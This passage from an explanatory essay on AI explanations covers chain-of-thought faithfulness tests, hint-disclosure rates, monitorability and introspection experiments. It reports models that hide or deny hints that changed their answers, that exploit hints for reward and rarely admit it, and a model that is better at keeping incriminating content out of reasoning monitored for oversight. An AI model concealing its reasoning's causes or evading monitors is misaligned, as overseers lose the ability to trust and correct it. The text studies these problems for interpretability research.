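Mahale proposes that a company should file a circuit-based claim only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. Even the most lenient version requires 80%. In the study, a statement about which part of the prompt mattered reached 72.9%, and no other statement came close to the threshold. Asking companies to report this share is a good idea because a regulator could then see how far the claim depends on the analyst's choices. But an analysis should count only if its circuit passes a test of whether it reproduces the behaviour. Otherwise, poor circuits could outnumber good ones and determine the result, or make a well-supported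 claim look unstable.

The study covers one model, one task and the options in one software library. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared. The percentages may be quite different for other models. For GPT-2 small, they are a good reason to report a circuit with its size, its accuracy and the choices that produced it, and to call it "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" unless someone has ruled out alternatives.

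## Language models that explain their own answers

An analyst had to make seven choices to find a circuit in GPT-2 small. Someone who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer makes none of those choices and gets a fluent reply within seconds.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, calculating each token from all the text so far. Two kinds of text can be taken for an explanation of its answer. A self-explanation comes after the answer, when a user asks for reasons, so it can't have caused the answer. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of reasoning text.

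Suppose someone asks a language model to work out the running network's output at (2, 1). The model writes that the units have the values 3 and 1, then answers 4. A researcher can change the 3 to a 5 in the reasoning text and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 6, it used the written number. If it still answers 4, it got the total in some other way. This test doesn't work on an explanation written after the answer, because editing the explanation can't change an answer the model has already given.

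*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) compares a model's reasoning text with its explanations of its own answers. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning text, such as a thought about avoiding Lincoln. The more extreme insertions reduced the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that included the targeted item from 99.7% to 26.4%. But its explanations disclosed the inserted thought in only 5.1% of cases, or 35.3% when the thought was plausible.

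### Cause, justification or behaviour

Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen applicants, and the model writes "refuse, because the old debt is high". We can read this as a report of the inner cause of the refusal, which is false if the model refused because of the applicant's postcode. We can also read it as a justification to the lender, which succeeds if a high old debt is a good reason to refuse someone, whatever led the model to refuse. Or we can treat the sentence as behaviour that itself needs explaining, and a researcher might look for the circuit that produced the word "debt".

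A sentence can be all of these at once, but only a true report of what caused the refusal would give an applicant what the European Court requires.

Mattioli and colleagues class self-explanation as an approach that "rejects (or ignores) the existence of absolute explanations", because the explanation comes from comparing two or more of the model's outputs. "Ignores" fairly describes the procedure, which doesn't check the calculation that led to the answer, but it doesn't fit the content of the explanations. An explanation such as "Because the old debt is high" names a definite cause, and a user who believes it assumes there was one. The classification fits better if we read self-explanations only as justifications.

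Mattioli and colleagues' view of self-explanation doesn't carry over to reasoning text. Their example is a 2023 study of models explaining their own output, whereas reasoning text is a step in producing the output. Editing that step and rerunning the model is closer to the mechanistic methods, which they class as realist. But reasoning text can be a real part of the computation, as an ontic explanation requires, and still misdescribe the rest of it.

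### Adding a hint to the question

The standard test of whether such text is faithful has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the text mentions the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate, which many papers call a faithfulness rate:

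disclosure rate = changed answers whose text mentions the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of biasing a model's prompt and checking whether its reasoning text mentions the bias, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). For instance, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their reasoning text didn't mention why.

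Reasoning models are better at mentioning the cues that change their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the answers the cue had changed, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Neither model ever mentioned another kind of cue when it had changed their answers.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

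Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and similar hints, all pointing to wrong answers. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests this was partly because the new hints were more explicit, so a disclosure rate isn't a fixed property of a model.

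The measured rate of disclosure also depends on how disclosure is judged. For Young's main figures, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as disclosure, and passed only the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judged by one model | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
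| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models disclose the professor's opinion more often than any other hint by one count, but second least often by the other. Much of that gap probably comes from texts in which the model mentions the professor but presents its answer as based on something else. Whether these texts count as disclosures depends on whether the model must only name the hint or also admit that it influenced the answer.

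Young also found that, by a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. But the models were told to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter cannot mention the hint. The gap still shows that a user who sees only the final answer may miss a cause that appears in the reasoning text.

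### What a missing hint shows

If a hint changed a model's answer and the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has omitted a cause. Researchers need repeated runs to be sure that the hint changed the answer, because any change to a prompt can alter the answer when the choice is close. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers may have changed to the hinted option for other reasons.

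Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a cause without being unfaithful. Any readable account of a large network's computation has to leave things out, and a text that doesn't mention the hint may still describe part of what happened. This is right about explanations in general, but if the model chose A without the hint and B with it, then the hint is the answer to "why B rather than A?" On van Fraassen's account of contrast classes, leaving out the hint is a serious omission for anyone who asks that question, but it would matter less to someone who asked why the model chose B rather than C.

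Zaman and Srivastava also measured whether text that doesn't mention the hint carries its influence anyway. They let the model write one text for the original question and another for the hinted question, then swapped them. With p as the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(original question, original text)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted text) − p(original question, original text)

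Suppose p is 10% with the original question and text. If adding the hint to the question raises p to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If keeping the original question but swapping in the text written under the hint raises p to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points, even though that text never mentions the hint. In the experiments with three small models and the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero on every dataset.

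The text in these cases was a real cause of the answer, not something added after the model had settled on one. But the result is less reassuring than Zaman and Srivastava suggest, because the text is still misleading about where the answer came from. A reader sees an argument for B and can't tell that the model wrote it because of the professor.

Their other main argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. When gemma-3-4b-it was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its texts would also reach about 89% in 16 attempts. A user normally gets one text, and that text is no more accurate because the model might have mentioned the hint in another.

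Some explanations deny an influence on the answer rather than just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had affected their answer. Such a denial is false, and we can reject it without a theory of how complete an explanation should be.

Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Suppose the text mentions the professor and then gives two chemical reasons for B. The model may have used both reasons, one or neither, and the test counts the text as a disclosure in every case. The test also covers only causes that researchers thought to plant. To check the chemical reasons, they would have to change the relevant facts in the question, or edit the reasons in the text, and see whether the answer changed. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning text of Claude models in this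 way in 2023, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

### Less informative reasoning text

An incomplete text can still be useful if it contains what a particular reader needs. Researchers use a pragmatic standard called monitorability, which, unlike faithfulness, measures how well a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for in reasoning text.

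OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning text omits a cause. It does show that the text can vary with the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with reading it as a plain record of the computation. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

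How much of a model's computation appears in its written reasoning can also depend on the model's design. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal values through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less about Astra's own text than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque to people. Such a model's written reasoning could accurately describe every step it mentions and still cover only a small part of the computation.

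### Checking reports against internal states

A language model's made-up report about its internal state reads just like a genuine one, so conversation alone can't show which it is. Researchers can test these reports by putting a known state into the network and checking whether the model's report matches it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models made by Anthropic, his employer. He recorded the pattern of internal values that represents a concept, added it to the model's values during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model about its internal state. In some set-ups, the models detected the added concept and named it correctly. Lindsey calls this a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, and warns that adding concepts puts a model in an unnatural situation.

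In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell the model in the prompt that they will inject a "thought" in half of the trials and use the rest as controls. Macar and colleagues report that models with public weights detected injections at modest rates, but never claimed one in a control trial. A "yes" in this experiment is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. The models lacked the ability to detect injections before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

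Models can detect a change more easily than they can describe it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying the injected concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. This seriously limits such reports as explanations, because "something affected my answer" may be true but doesn't give the cause. The wording of the question also matters. In the basic set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

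Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for the internal states that a model's reports depend on. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients to find a pattern of internal values for each token in the vocabulary. The pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates patterns the model can generally put into words from those that happen to affect one sentence.

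In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern, it answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, since the lens selects patterns by their effect on words. The tests on reasoning are more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping in the ant pattern changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

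For some tasks, a model reasons with the states that it can report, but for others it doesn't. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, a swap changed the line length that the model reported for a text from 46 characters to 65 but didn't change where it broke the line.

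Anthropic concludes that these reportable states play no part in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. If so, a model's explanation of how it chose a verb ending will probably draw on general knowledge about grammar, so it might be correct but contain only what a textbook could supply.

The same paper supports treating reasoning text as part of the computation. Suppressing the reportable states hurt the model's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model doesn't have to hold the steps internally when it writes them down.

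### When a self-report is evidence

*Latent Introspection* requires a genuine report to be accurate, causally connected to the state it describes, and unavailable to outsiders without special access. The last condition excludes reports that another person or model could have produced by reading the same conversation. Such reports can be true, but they add nothing to what we already know about the mechanism.

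A report that is causally connected to an internal state is evidence about why a model did something only if that state also contributed to the behaviour. In the Spanish passage example, the report "French" was connected to an internal state in this way, but that state didn't make the model continue in Spanish. In the spider example, researchers could ask the model which animal it had in mind and how many legs the animal had, then make the swap. If both answers changed together, and neither changed after an irrelevant swap of the same size, "I was thinking of a spider" would be evidence about how the model reached 8.

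A model's report on its own answer can still be useful when such swaps are possible, because interventions are slow and most users can't perform them. Researchers could use interventions to calibrate a kind of report, much as people check a new thermometer against known temperatures before relying on it. The calibration would hold only for similar questions and the same model, and further training could undo it.

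Training can also change the mechanism to fit the report. In another experiment in the July paper, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and largely reverted when the researchers removed the newly acquired states. The same training might fail for behaviour that doesn't use reportable states. For example, training a model to explain better how it breaks lines might improve only the explanation.
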